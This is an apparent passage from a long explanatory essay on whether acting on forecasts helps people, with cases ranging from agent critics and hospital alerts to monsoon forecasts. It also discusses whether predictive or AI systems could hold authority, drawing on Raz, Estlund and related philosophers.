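Two earlier randomised trials of similar systems had also been discouraging. In 2014 the US Department of Education assigned about half of 73 schools, with roughly 38,000 students in all, to use an early-warning system. After a year, the system had slightly reduced chronic absence but had no effect on suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools reached similar conclusions. Neither trial lasted long enough to show whether the systems help more students graduate. Raji and colleagues mention later work that found significant improvements in graduation at some sites,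 so the record is mixed.

### A critic that interrupts

Software agents allow a cleaner test because researchers can run the same task with and without an intervention. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) used a small language model as a critic to estimate the chance that other language models would fail as they worked through tasks step by step. On recorded runs of tasks it hadn't seen in training, the critic's AUC was 0.94. Whenever its estimate exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning.

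The study tested three agents on 100 questions that require combining several facts (HotPotQA), 30 harder research tasks (GAIA) and 202 simulated household chores (ALFWorld). Each agent worked alone and then with four versions of the critic, covering both kinds of intervention, each with and without recalibrated probabilities. The table shows each agent's success rate alone and the range of changes in that rate, in percentage points, across the four versions.

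| Agent | HotPotQA alone | Change | GAIA alone | Change | ALFWorld alone | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | −7.3 to −2.3 | 18.9% | −10.0 to −4.4 | 5.8% | +1.1 to +2.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | −3.6 to 0 | 34.4% | −11.1 to −3.3 | 14.7% | −1.3 to +1.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | −29.3 to −25.5 | 46.7% | −34.5 to −30.0 | 16.1% | −0.8 to +0.5 |

No version of the critic improved any agent's results on the questions or the research tasks, and every version made MiniMax's results much worse. On the household chores, which all three agents usually failed, the critic made little difference except for a small gain for Qwen.

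Vasudev and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple identity. Let p be the share of tasks at which the agent fails alone, r the share of those failures that the critic turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then

change in success = p × r − (1 − p) × d

In one run of the 100 questions, Qwen alone failed at 42 and succeeded at 58. The critic turned seven of the failures into successes (r = 0.17) and 11 of the successes into failures (d = 0.19), so the agent lost four points. The critic breaks even when Qwen's failure rate, p, equals d/(r + d), so at these rates it would have helped only if Qwen had failed at more than 53% of the questions. In a pilot on the household chores, the critic turned over half of the successes into failures, but there were few successes to lose because Qwen failed 89% of the time.

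On the 100 questions, all the losses came from runs in which the agent alone had the right answer within its first step or two. One question asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners. Qwen immediately gave the correct answer, "gweilo", but after three interruptions it answered in Chinese characters instead of the required English term. MiniMax often got stuck in a loop of interruptions and ran out of steps. With the critic, it gave no answer to 46% of the questions, up from 3% without it.

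The critic was probably less accurate in use than its AUC suggests. In that run of 100 questions, it interrupted Qwen at least three times on 78, though Qwen alone would have failed at only 42, so it must have interrupted at least 36 tasks that would have gone well. A critic with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms at a particular threshold. In a separate comparison, Qwen got 51% of the questions right with the critic and 49% with equally frequent random interruptions.

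More accurate predictions would have helped, but not much. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that a perfect critic, which stepped in only when the agent was going to fail, would have added 4.0 to 7.7 points. Letting the agent try each question twice and keeping the better answer would have added 6.7 to 11.0. They call the gap between these two gains a "disruption tax" and put it at 6 to 11 points, but their own success rates give gaps of only 2.0 to 7.0 points. The name is also misleading, because a perfect critic never disrupts a run that would have succeeded. Its gains are small because a warning rarely rescues a failing run.

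These results come from simple interventions on three open-weight models. The paper's pooled counts of rescued and spoiled runs imply that the critic helped Qwen and GLM overall on the questions and research tasks, which doesn't fit its main results. The researchers' advice to try a critic on about 50 tasks before using it is still sensible. A pilot of that size would reveal a collapse like MiniMax's, though not a change of two or three points.

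### How to test a policy

Randomising a policy is the most reliable way to find out what it does. A hospital group could choose at random which doctors receive a forecast, then compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. Choosing patients at random would give a larger sample, but a doctor who receives alerts about some patients may start treating the others differently too.

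Raji and colleagues stress that a prediction can help only by changing what somebody decides. They therefore recommend measuring the forecast's effect on decisions separately from the decisions' effect on outcomes. If doctors ignore an alert, the hospital should change how it presents the alert or who receives it. If doctors act on the alert but patients do no better, the hospital needs a better treatment, and a more accurate alert is unlikely to help.

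A trial is expensive and tests only the policies it includes. But if an organisation has been choosing its actions partly at random, it can use its records to estimate how a policy that it never tried would have done. Statisticians call this off-policy evaluation. Let μ(a|x) be the probability that the old policy took action a in circumstances x, and let π(a|x) be the same probability under the new policy. If c is the cost recorded each time, the estimated average cost of the new policy is

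(1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ|xᵢ)] cᵢ

The ratio π/μ is called an importance weight, where π is the new policy's probability of taking the action and μ is the old policy's. An occasion counts more if the new policy would take that action more often than the old one did. The estimate is right on average because the action occurred with probability μ under the old policy, and μ × (π/μ) = π.

Suppose the town doesn't yet trust its calibrated river forecaster. Each week it opens the gate with a probability of 20%, whatever the forecast, and writes down the forecast, the action and the cost. As before, opening the gate costs 10 and high water costs 40 if the gate is shut. The town wants to know what it would have paid if it had opened the gate after every warning and at no other time. A typical thousand weeks look like this:

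| Forecast | Gate | Weeks | Recorded cost | Weight | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Open | 50 | 500 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 2,500 |
| Warning | Shut | 200 | 5,440 | 0 | 0 |
| Silence | Open | 150 | 1,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Silence | Shut | 600 | 960 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 1,200 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 8,400 | | 3,700 |

The town paid 8.4 a week. From the same records, it can correctly estimate that following the forecaster would have cost 3.7 a week, even though it never did so.

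The method needs overlap, meaning that μ(a|x) must be above zero wherever π(a|x) is. If the town had never opened the gate after a warning, its records would contain no weeks to reweight. Rare actions are almost as bad. If the town had opened the gate only 1% of the time, it would expect two or three weeks with both a warning and an open gate, each with a weight of 100. If there happened to be five such weeks, the estimated cost of opening the gate on warnings would be twice the true figure.

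Weights multiply when a policy involves a series of decisions that affect one another. A town that opened the gate 20% of the time would have followed a plan to open it for ten weeks in a row by chance about once in ten million attempts. Off-policy evaluation also assumes that people will respond to the new policy as they did to the old one, so it can't show whether residents will stop believing the warnings.

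### The customers most likely to leave

Companies often use statistical models to predict which customers are about to leave, then send them an offer. Ascarza (2018) questioned this practice in *Retention Futility*, using two field experiments. A North American membership organisation added a gift to some renewal letters, and a Middle Eastern phone company texted some customers an offer of extra credit. Both chose the recipients at random, so their records included similar customers with and without the offer, which is the overlap needed to compare different ways of choosing customers.

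Customers at the highest risk of leaving were not the most likely to respond to a retention offer. According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for Retention Futility*, choosing customers by their estimated response instead of their risk reduced the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, the offer caused more of the highest-risk customers to leave.

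*The perils of proactive churn prevention using plan recommendations*, by Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, reports an earlier experiment in which a company encouraged customers to switch to the plan that would be cheapest for them. Over the next three months, 10% of these customers left, compared with 6% of a control group. The advice seems to have drawn customers' attention to their past usage and made them less reluctant to change plans.

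Susan Athey, Niall Keleher and Jann Spiess (2025) found the same problem in a public service when they tested reminders to more than 53,000 American college students to renew their financial aid applications. In one year, reminding everyone raised early applications by 6.4 percentage points from 37%. Targeting the students least likely to apply was harmful, and those with a moderate chance of applying responded best. The researchers estimated that using their preferred rule to choose half of the students would achieve about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone, compared with 50% for a random half.

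### Bail decisions and the missing outcomes

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013 to predict which defendants would miss their court dates if judges released them before trial. They estimated from a simulation that using the model's predictions could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing missed court dates.

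The main difficulty is that nobody knows whether the jailed defendants would have come to court. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. Suppose a hundred defendants look identical in the database, but 60 of them have family in the courtroom. Of those 60, 10% would miss their court date, compared with 50% of the other 40. The judge notices the families and releases only the 60. The records then show a 10% risk for this type of defendant, so a model would predict ten missed dates if all hundred were released, when the actual number would be 26.

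The researchers avoided part of the problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. In New York, chance largely determines which judge hears a case, so different judges see similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 out of 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers know what happened to all 90 whom the lenient judges released. The model can pick the ten riskiest of them to jail, and the researchers can then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judges released, without guessing any missing outcomes.

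This comparison tests only a combination in which a lenient judge decides first and the model then jails more people, so it can't show what would happen if the model released someone whom even the lenient judges had jailed. The headline estimates depend on those missing outcomes, which the researchers filled in from similar defendants whom judges had released. The simulation also assumes that courts would follow the model's recommendations.

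In practice, judges often don't. When Dane County in Wisconsin gave judges a risk score in randomly chosen cases, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that it did not significantly improve their decisions about cash bail. That score came from a much simpler tool than the New York model, so the trial doesn't refute the simulation. A study by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2025) is more favourable to algorithms. It found that 90% of the judges in one bail system did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, though the other 10% did better. (Whether courts should use such scores at all is a separate question.)

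### Alerts in hospitals

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence that acting on predictions can work. In a trial of 15,965 patients in Taiwan, Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues (2024) used a model that estimated patients' risk of dying by analyzing their electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. In the intervention group, doctors received a warning when the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of this group had died, compared with 4.3% of the control group. The 95% confidence interval for the relative reduction in the death rate ran from 1% to 30%, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

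The benefit was mainly among patients with high-risk recordings, whose death rate fell by about 31%. These patients also received more intensive care. Both findings make the result more convincing, because they are what one would expect if the warnings worked by changing treatment. The researchers couldn't say exactly which changes in care had saved lives.

In an earlier programme in California, the health-care organisation Kaiser Permanente used a model to predict which patients on ordinary wards would soon die or need intensive care. Trained nurses in a central office reviewed each alert and called the hospital, where a rapid-response team followed a set procedure. Gabriel Escobar and colleagues (2020) compared patients who set off alerts with similar patients in hospitals that hadn't yet started the programme. Those in the programme were 16% less likely to die within 30 days. The order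 in which hospitals joined wasn't random, so other differences may account for some of the gap.

A hospital can't count on such results just because its software has a good reported score. Raji and colleagues describe a widely used model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's reported AUC was above 0.80, but when outside researchers tested it in 2021, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It also flagged so many patients without sepsis that staff began to distrust the alerts.

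### The monsoon and the flood

Farmers in India have to decide what to plant before they know when the monsoon will arrive. An early monsoon usually means a long growing season, which suits cash crops such as cotton. If the monsoon is late, a lower-value crop may be better. In *The value of forecasts*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 250 villages into three groups. Farmers in the first group received a forecast of when the monsoon would start, those in the second received insurance, and those in the third received neither.

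The forecasts used a method developed at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. Burlig told Global Issues in *Indias Farmers Could Use Better Monsoon Forecasts* (2024) that the forecasts were especially accurate over Telangana, the state where the trial took place. They changed farmers' expectations, and the farmers then changed how much land they cultivated, which crops they grew and how much they spent on supplies.

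The effects depended on what a farmer had expected. *Long Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, an account of the same trial, reports that farmers who received good news planted more and spent more on their crops. Their farm profits rose if they escaped flooding, which a forecast of the monsoon's start doesn't predict. Farmers who received bad news planted less and earned less from farming, but did more business outside it. A study that measured only the average harvest could have missed much of this, because some farmers did well by planting more and others by planting less.

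Overall, the forecasts raised an index of welfare by 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move a typical farmer from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The gain is small, but forecasts are cheap to send to many people. Unlike insurance, which can compensate a farmer for a bad season, a forecast can help him avoid planting the wrong crop. A newer version of the study, Burlig, Jina and colleagues' *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (2025), puts more emphasis on farmers' own beliefs about the weather, which it finds drive their behaviour.

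Much larger programmes followed. The non-profit Precision Development (PxD) sent forecasts to 9.45 million farmers in five Indian states in 2024, according to its *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry led a programme that reached 38 million, using forecasts that combined two machine-learning weather models. The organisers had chosen the models by testing how well they predicted the local start of the monsoon. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) explains that this test was necessary because developers usually train such models to reduce worldwide errors over periods of less than a day, not to predict a seasonal change that matters to farmers.

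The 2025 system also included a statistical model of what farmers could already expect. A farmer who has seen no monsoon by 20 June can rule out an early June arrival, so his expectations change during the season even without a forecast. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* reports that the combined system was more skilful at longer lead times than any of its parts, and that it predicted an unusual dry period early in the summer of 2025. These results are good evidence about the forecasts, but they don't show that 38 million farmers gained as much as those in the trial, who lived where the original forecasts were especially accurate. To measure the gain at this scale, the ministry would need to compare farmers who received the forecasts with similar farmers who didn't.

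Forecasts can also help organisations send aid before a disaster. In July 2020, when forecasters expected severe flooding along the Jamuna river in Bangladesh, the World Food Programme sent about $53 to each of more than 23,000 households. Ashley Pople and colleagues (2021) found that these households were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that the programme hadn't reached, and that they were still eating better three months later.

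This was not a randomised trial, and it compared households that were paid with households that were not, so it is better evidence that the money helped than that sending it early helped. To find out what the forecast added, an agency would have to pay everyone the same amount and choose at random who received it before the flood and who received it after. False alarms do less harm with cash payments than with a river gate, because a poor family can still use the money if the flood never comes.

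### What the successful cases had in common

More accurate predictions did not always help people more. The agents' critic did the most damage, even though its AUC of 0.94 was higher than that of Wisconsin's system.

In the successful cases, people already knew of a useful action and needed to know when to take it. Doctors knew how to treat a patient whose condition was getting worse. Farmers knew which crops suited a long season, and they got the forecast before planting. They could also combine it with what they knew about their own land and money. Counsellors in Wisconsin, by contrast, learned which students to worry about but not what would help them. The critic could only prompt an agent to reconsider, which is unhelpful when the agent is already right.

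The help must also do little harm to those who don't need it. An extra examination is usually a minor inconvenience for a healthy patient, while an interruption often made an agent fail at a task it would have got right. But these studies are few and differ in many ways, so we can't tell from them which of these features matters most. Researchers may also be more likely to publish a trial that succeeded.

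### Better forecasts or more help

An organisation with a limited budget may have to choose between improving its forecasts and helping more people. Suppose 100 of a county's 1,000 poorest families will lose their homes this year, and the county can afford to help 50 families. If its model is right about half of the families it selects, the help reaches 25 families who need it. Improving the model so that it is right 55% of the time would raise this to 27.5. If the county instead helped five more families, and 45% of them needed it, the total would be 27.25. The two options reach almost the same number of families in need, so the county should choose the cheaper one.

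Even a perfect model would only double the number of families reached, to 50. With 1,000 places, the county could reach all 100 without any model. But if it currently chose families at random, only five of the 50 would need help, and a model that was right half the time would raise that to 25. Better prediction therefore matters most when help is scarce and the current selection method is poor. Once a fairly good model exists, adding capacity often helps more. Raji and colleagues cite several recent studies in which expanding access did more for social welfare than improving accuracy.

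Wisconsin may not have needed individual forecasts. Perdomo and colleagues found that facts about schools and districts, such as their size, budget and average income, predicted dropout nearly as well as the full model. Students in the same school had similar chances of dropping out regardless of their test scores, largely because rich and poor families lived in different districts. The researchers argue that the state could have achieved at least as much by directing help to the schools with the worst records, without collecting detailed information about each student.

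Perdomo and colleagues assume that help works equally well for every student who isn't already very likely to graduate. If tutoring works only for students who are failing mathematics, a school still has to find out who they are. They also warn against applying the result to places with a very different geography, such as New York City. But in Wisconsin, five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and finding those schools didn't require a model of each student.

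## Does knowing better give a right to decide?

The argument's fourth premise is that whoever can achieve a better outcome by acting on a forecast is entitled to do so. To test it, suppose the first three premises are true, so that the town's forecaster is calibrated, the gate works perfectly, and opening it after every warning does as much good as the town expected.

Suppose that a neighbouring farmer bears the cost of 10 each time the gate is opened, because the diverted water damages her field, and that nobody has asked her. In a typical hundred weeks, the town opens the gate 25 times, which saves it 17 × 40 = 680 and costs her 250. The forecast is still worth 4.3 a week overall, which is the town's gain of 6.8 minus the farmer's loss of 2.5.

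The town might claim a right to command the farmer and a separate right to put water on her land. *Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2007) defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid other people's actions by commanding them. If the town orders the farmer to move her cattle uphill, she has a duty to obey only if the town has this authority. Opening the gate puts water on her land without commanding her to do anything, and the town needs a justification for that even if she has no duty to obey its commands.

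### Plato's navigator

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates describes a ship whose owner is strong but rather deaf and short-sighted, and knows little about sailing. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, though none of them has studied navigation. They dismiss the one man who understands winds and stars as a useless stargazer. Plato thought cities treated philosophers the same way.

An old argument against democracy holds that the few who know the answers should rule. The philosopher Renford Bambrough objected in the 1950s that knowing how to reach a port doesn't tell a navigator which port the ship should sail to. The river forecaster likewise knows only part of the answer. Plato could reply that his philosophers also know which port is the right one, but the forecaster can't claim that kind of knowledge.

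Some defenders of democracy deny that the few know best. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right slightly more often than not, the majority of a large group is more likely to be right than any one voter. Estlund says a group of 1,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time is "almost certain" to be right, but the chance is about 73%. With 10,000 voters, it is 98%. Estlund doesn't rely on the theorem, because voters who share a prejudice can easily do worse than a coin toss. He accepts that some people know better but denies that this gives them authority.

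### Raz's account of authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known modern account of how knowing better could sometimes give someone a right to decide. Under his "normal justification thesis", quoted in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011), the normal way to show that A has authority over B is to show that B is likely to follow the reasons that already apply to B better by treating A's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

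Someone who treats a directive as binding lets it replace some of their own reasons instead of weighing it alongside them. Suppose a ship's captain has to choose between two channels into a harbour. He would choose correctly 70% of the time and a local pilot 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If he always follows the pilot, he will be right 90% of the time. If he trusts his own judgement in half of their disagreements, he will be right only 80% of the time, because the pilot is right in nearly four out of five disagreements.

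Raz adds an independence condition, which says that the thesis justifies authority only in matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. A friend might be better than you at predicting whom you would be happy with, but that doesn't give the friend authority over whom you marry.

The subject must also be able to know that the authority knows better. Placani criticises this part of Raz's theory in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, but Viehoff (2016) gives a good reason for something like it in *Authority and Expertise*. Obeying an expert is supposed to make up for the subject's own unreliability, which it can't do if the subject is equally unreliable at picking the expert. If the captain has to choose between the real pilot and an impostor who is right half the time, obeying the one he picks will help him only if he picks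 the real pilot more than half the time.

The river forecaster passes this test because anyone can count how many warnings were followed by floods. Viehoff gives the similar example of a shoemaker, whom people can judge by whether the shoes fit, even if they couldn't make shoes themselves. Moral expertise is different because people can judge someone's past moral decisions only by their own moral views. If they disagree about morality, they will identify different experts, so no single expert will have authority over most of them. The forecaster's record is good evidence of knowledge about the river, but nobody can compile a comparable record of who judges correctly whether the town matters more than the field.

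Viehoff also describes a passenger who has a heart attack on a plane. A doctor on board can't perform the treatment himself, so he tells another passenger what to do. She should obey him because she already has a duty to save a life when it requires little sacrifice, and following his orders is the best way to fulfil it. If she had no such duty, his orders wouldn't create one. Similarly, if the farmer has a duty to help when the town is in danger, she may learn from a flood warning when to help, but the forecaster's skill doesn't show that she has that duty.

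### Giving advice and giving orders

The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that better guidance gives people a reason to follow advice, but doesn't give the adviser a right to command them. He imagines that he would provide better for his retirement if he did whatever a financial expert told him. Raz's thesis then seems to give her authority over him. But if he ignores her, he is only being foolish, because he has no duty to obey her and she has no right to demand that he comply.

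Darwall (2011) says in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that the benefits of obedience are "reasons of the wrong kind" to establish authority. Similarly, an offer of money to believe that the Earth is flat gives you a reason to want the belief but no evidence that it is true.

Raz agreed that the financial expert has no authority to command, but denied that his thesis implies otherwise. Once she has named the best pension fund and Darwall believes her, he knows as much about that choice as she does, so the thesis doesn't apply. Star and Delmas (2011) also side with Raz on what they take to be Darwall's strongest criticism, although they propose an account of authority that differs from both.

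Raz's reply may save his theory, but it weakens the forecaster's claim to authority. Once the forecaster announces a 68% chance of high water, everyone in town who believes it knows as much about this week's risk as the forecaster does, so the forecaster's knowledge no longer gives them a reason to obey. A right to rule that depended on keeping the forecasts secret would be strange.

Raz's account works better when people need to coordinate. Suppose the river has three gates. Opening any one of them saves the town, but opening two floods a village downstream. Even after all three gatekeepers hear the warning, they need someone to say which gate to open, because the instruction is what makes one choice right. Drivers need a rule about which side of the road to use for the same reason. But the gatekeepers must all be willing to follow whoever gives the instruction, and that person may not be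 the best forecaster.

### The right not to suffer incompetent rule

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) tries to avoid inferring authority from knowledge. Under his competence principle, it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, as a result of an incompetent decision. In one of his examples, a jury convicts a defendant without listening to the evidence. In another, a doctor chooses a drug by consulting a witchdoctor, who reads its name in alphabet soup. The doctor wrongs the patient even if the drug happens to be the right one.

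Brennan thinks voters also have power over other people, so they should have to show some competence before they vote, perhaps by passing an exam. He says this doesn't commit him to thinking experts should be in charge, because he argues only that incompetent people should not be.

The farmer could use this principle against the town. If the council opened the gate because of letters in a bowl of alphabet soup, she could reasonably complain, even if high water came that week. She could also complain if the council ignored a free and accurate forecast and flooded her field in a week with little risk. Good forecasts can therefore raise the standard of care that decision-makers must meet.

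But the council can meet that standard by listening to the forecaster, without giving up control of the gate. Even if everyone on the council is incompetent, the competence principle doesn't put the forecaster in charge. Brennan leaves open whether anyone should be in charge and what would give them the right to be.

### Estlund's reply to the experts

Estlund argues that a doctor's right to treat people comes mainly from their consent, not from the doctor's expertise. Few people have consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis, and assuming that expertise provides one is the expert/boss fallacy.

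Estlund's main argument against basing political authority on expertise is that other people may reasonably doubt who the experts are. If knowledge of the truth were enough, the followers of the true religion, whichever it is, would be entitled to rule everyone else. Estlund instead requires a justification that is acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. A mistaken view can be qualified, but the views of crazy or vicious people, such as those who think their own race should rule the others, are not.

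Estlund still thinks knowledge matters. A jury's verdict can bind people even when it is wrong, but only because trials are better than chance at finding the truth. He thinks democratic laws get their authority in a similar way. They have to come from the most reliable procedure that is acceptable from all qualified points of view, even if some expert would be more reliable.

One reply is that Estlund's requirement rules out less than he thinks. According to *Estlund on Epistocracy*, his argument doesn't rule out some forms of rule by experts, and Viehoff mentions critics who doubt that there is a principled way to decide which views are qualified. The river forecaster also has a public record that hardly anyone could reasonably dispute, so the requirement doesn't stop the town from relying on it. But the requirement still applies to any claim that the forecaster knows how to weigh the town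 against the field.

*Estlund on Epistocracy* offers a more practical reason not to put experts in charge. The available options may depend on how people make the decision. Suppose the farmer will move her cattle and harvest early if she has a say in running the gate, and that this reduces the damage each time from 10 to 4. If the forecaster acts alone, the average weekly loss to everyone is 3.7. If the farmer and the town decide together, it is 3.4, even if they foolishly ignore one warning in five.

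The farmer might also refuse to cooperate for bad reasons. Estlund argues that a wrongful refusal doesn't always free people from authority. If a neighbour has helped you a lot, and it would be wrong to refuse to help clean his garage under his direction, you may have a duty to follow his instructions there whether or not you agree. Estlund calls this "normative consent". It might give the farmer a duty to move her cattle when the town tells her to.

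But he doesn't extend this to property. If you wrongly refuse to lend someone your car, they still may not take it. By the same reasoning, the town may not flood the farmer's field merely because she was wrong to say no.

### Whose losses count

The town's best policy also depends on how much weight it gives to the farmer's losses. If it counts each unit of her loss as w units of its own, it should open the gate whenever the expected damage to the town is more than 10w. That damage is 27.2 after a warning and 1.6 when there is no warning.

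| Weight on the farmer's losses (w) | Best policy | Town's average weekly loss | Farmer's average weekly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Open every week | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | Open after a warning | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Never open | 8 | 0 |

Each policy is optimal for its own weight, and the forecasts are the same in every row. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, point out that any decision is the solution to some optimisation problem, so calling a decision optimal doesn't justify it. They add that anyone who builds an optimisation model assumes the decision-maker controls certain options, and so avoids the question of who ought to control them.

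A defender of optimisation can reply that every decision-maker must weigh these losses, including a council that votes by show of hands. Writing down a weight at least lets the farmer see it and object. People with different values may also agree on what to do. Opening the gate only after a warning is the best policy for any weight between 0.16 and 2.72, so the town doesn't have to agree on an exact weight.

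This is a good reply, but it doesn't settle who should bear the loss. With the forecast, the town could pay the farmer 10 every time and still gain 4.3 a week, though she is no better off until it pays her. Economists distinguish between a change whose winners could compensate the losers and one whose winners actually do.

Someone may have no right to choose a policy even if it has fair weights and full compensation. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that justifying a decision doesn't show that the people who made it had the authority to make it. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) adds that the more an institution pervades people's lives, the more important it is that the authority to govern it comes from those people.

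### From informing to imposing

A forecaster who expects high water can do much less than take over the gate. The options need different kinds of justification:

| Action | Example on the river | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Announce a 68% chance of high water | Honesty and a record that others can check |
| Advising | Recommend opening the gate | Also an understanding of what the listeners want and what it would cost others |
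| Nudging | Set the gate to open after a warning unless the keeper cancels it | The keeper's right to open it, openness about the arrangement and an easy way to refuse |
| Deciding by delegation | Run the gate under the town's rules | An appointment by people who have the right to make it, with limits and a way to end it |
| Imposing | Flood the field against the farmer's will | Public office or an emergency, usually compensation, and someone who must answer for the decision |

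Informing people leaves them free to do as they like, and it normally requires nobody's permission. Indian farmers who received monsoon forecasts, for example, made their own planting decisions. Advising goes further because a recommendation depends on values as well as probabilities. If the forecaster says "open the gate" without mentioning the field, the town may not realise that the advice gives the farmer's losses no weight.

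Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the term "nudge" in 2008, use it for changes in how a choice is presented that influence people without removing options or significantly changing their incentives. The default setting in the table is a nudge for the gatekeeper but not for the farmer, whose field floods whether or not the gatekeeper had an easy way to cancel. A forecaster who falsely announces a 100% chance of damage to bring out more volunteers is deceiving them rather than nudging them.

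Skill matters most in delegation. Viehoff distinguishes between obeying people because they are experts and choosing experts for positions that already carry authority. The town has a good reason to appoint its best forecaster as gatekeeper, but if it appoints somebody less skilled, that person has the authority instead. The town also can't delegate a right it never had, so if the council may not flood the field, it can't give the forecaster permission to do so.

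In May 2011, as the Mississippi rose to a record height at Cairo, Illinois, the US Army Corps of Engineers blew up part of a levee at Birds Point and flooded about 130,000 acres of Missouri farmland. Forecasts helped the Corps decide when to act, but its right to act came from Congress, which had approved the floodway in 1928, and from flooding rights the government had bought over most of the land decades earlier. Missouri went to court to stop the Corps and lost, and a general gave the order. The landowners still suffered badly, and many objected, but they knew who had made the decision and under what law.

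### Emergencies and refusals

In an emergency, people may sometimes use another person's property without permission. During a storm at Duluth in 1905, a crew kept their ship tied to a dock, and waves damaged the dock by driving the ship against it. The Minnesota Supreme Court decided in 1910 that the crew had acted prudently but the shipowner had to pay for the damage.

Suppose, similarly, that the river is rising, lives are in danger, and the gatekeeper has collapsed. A forecaster standing beside the gate may open it. The town should compensate the farmer, and the forecaster should explain the decision afterwards. The emergency does not give the forecaster a right to run the gate the following week.

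A good forecast can weaken the excuse of an emergency. The town knows that it will want to flood the field about 13 times a year, so it has time to negotiate with the farmer beforehand. If it waits until the water is rising to ask her, it is partly responsible for having no time left.

The limits are stricter when the patient is unwilling. Suppose an adult who understands her condition refuses a blood transfusion, and her doctor is 99% sure she will die without it. The doctor may explain the risk, recommend the transfusion and ask her again. But giving it to her by force or while she sleeps would be wrong, and becoming 99.9% sure wouldn't give the doctor the right to do it. On Raz's account, this is because deciding for herself what happens to her body matters more than making the best decision.

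If the patient arrives unconscious and nobody knows her wishes, the doctor may give her the transfusion, because most people would want it and there is no time to ask. If she has a dangerous infectious disease, public officials may be entitled to isolate her to protect others, though not necessarily to treat her. The farmer's refusal resembles this last case in that much of the harm falls on other people. That strengthens the town's case for acting, but the town still needs a public procedure and still owes the farmer compensation.

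### When doing nothing is wrong

Even with these limits, someone who foresees a serious harm and could easily prevent it may deserve blame for doing nothing.

In March 1928, two tugs were towing barges along the coast of New Jersey when a storm sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radios, so their captains missed the weather reports that would have led them to take shelter in port. In 1932, a US appeals court held the tugs' owners responsible for failing to get a forecast they could have had cheaply, even though most tug companies didn't yet supply radios.

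Learned Hand, the judge who wrote that decision, later proposed a general test. A person is careless if they skip a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. This is the meteorologists' cost-loss rule. After a flood warning, opening the gate costs 10 and prevents an expected loss of 27.2, so a town that owned the field would be careless to leave the gate shut.

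But the court was judging the people who already controlled the tugs, and it didn't suggest that the weather service could have seized them. Similarly, a forecast can make it wrong for a gatekeeper to do nothing, but it doesn't give the forecaster the right to operate the gate. The forecaster's own duty is mainly to warn people, which takes almost no effort and needs nobody's permission. Seeing high water coming and telling no one would be seriously wrong. If the town ignores the warning, the forecaster can repeat it, publish it and complain to whoever supervises the gatekeeper.

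The neighbour's field complicates the duty to act, because opening the gate protects the town by harming someone else. Many philosophers think harming a person needs a stronger justification than failing to prevent a harm of the same size. Others think only the consequences matter, and for them 27.2 against 10 is enough reason to open the gate. But they still have to consider the consequences of letting anyone who has a good forecast, or only thinks they have one, flood other people's land.

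### Can a predictive system have authority?

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) uses Raz's and Estlund's theories to examine the idea of giving a superintelligent AI system a limited role in government, on which it finds no established literature. On Raz's view, people don't have to understand how an authority reasons, but they must be able to judge its track record. The paper argues that people may be unable to judge the track record of a system far more capable than they are.

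This problem is more serious for some tasks than for others. Even if nobody understands the system, the town can check its flood forecasts by seeing whether the water rises. Its decisions are harder to check, because if it always follows the same rule, the town can't compare the results with weeks under a different rule. And if the system decides how to weigh the town against the field, no later observation will show whether it was right.

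Raz's account also requires more than good results. As *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) explains, philosophers of law who follow Raz think of an authority as someone who issues directives and claims to do so legitimately. A probability of 68% isn't a directive. Even a system that printed "open the gate" wouldn't necessarily be an authority. A traffic light directs drivers and helps them avoid accidents, but drivers who stop for it are obeying the law, not the light. Likewise, a predictive system could carry out a council's rule for the gate while the council keeps the authority.

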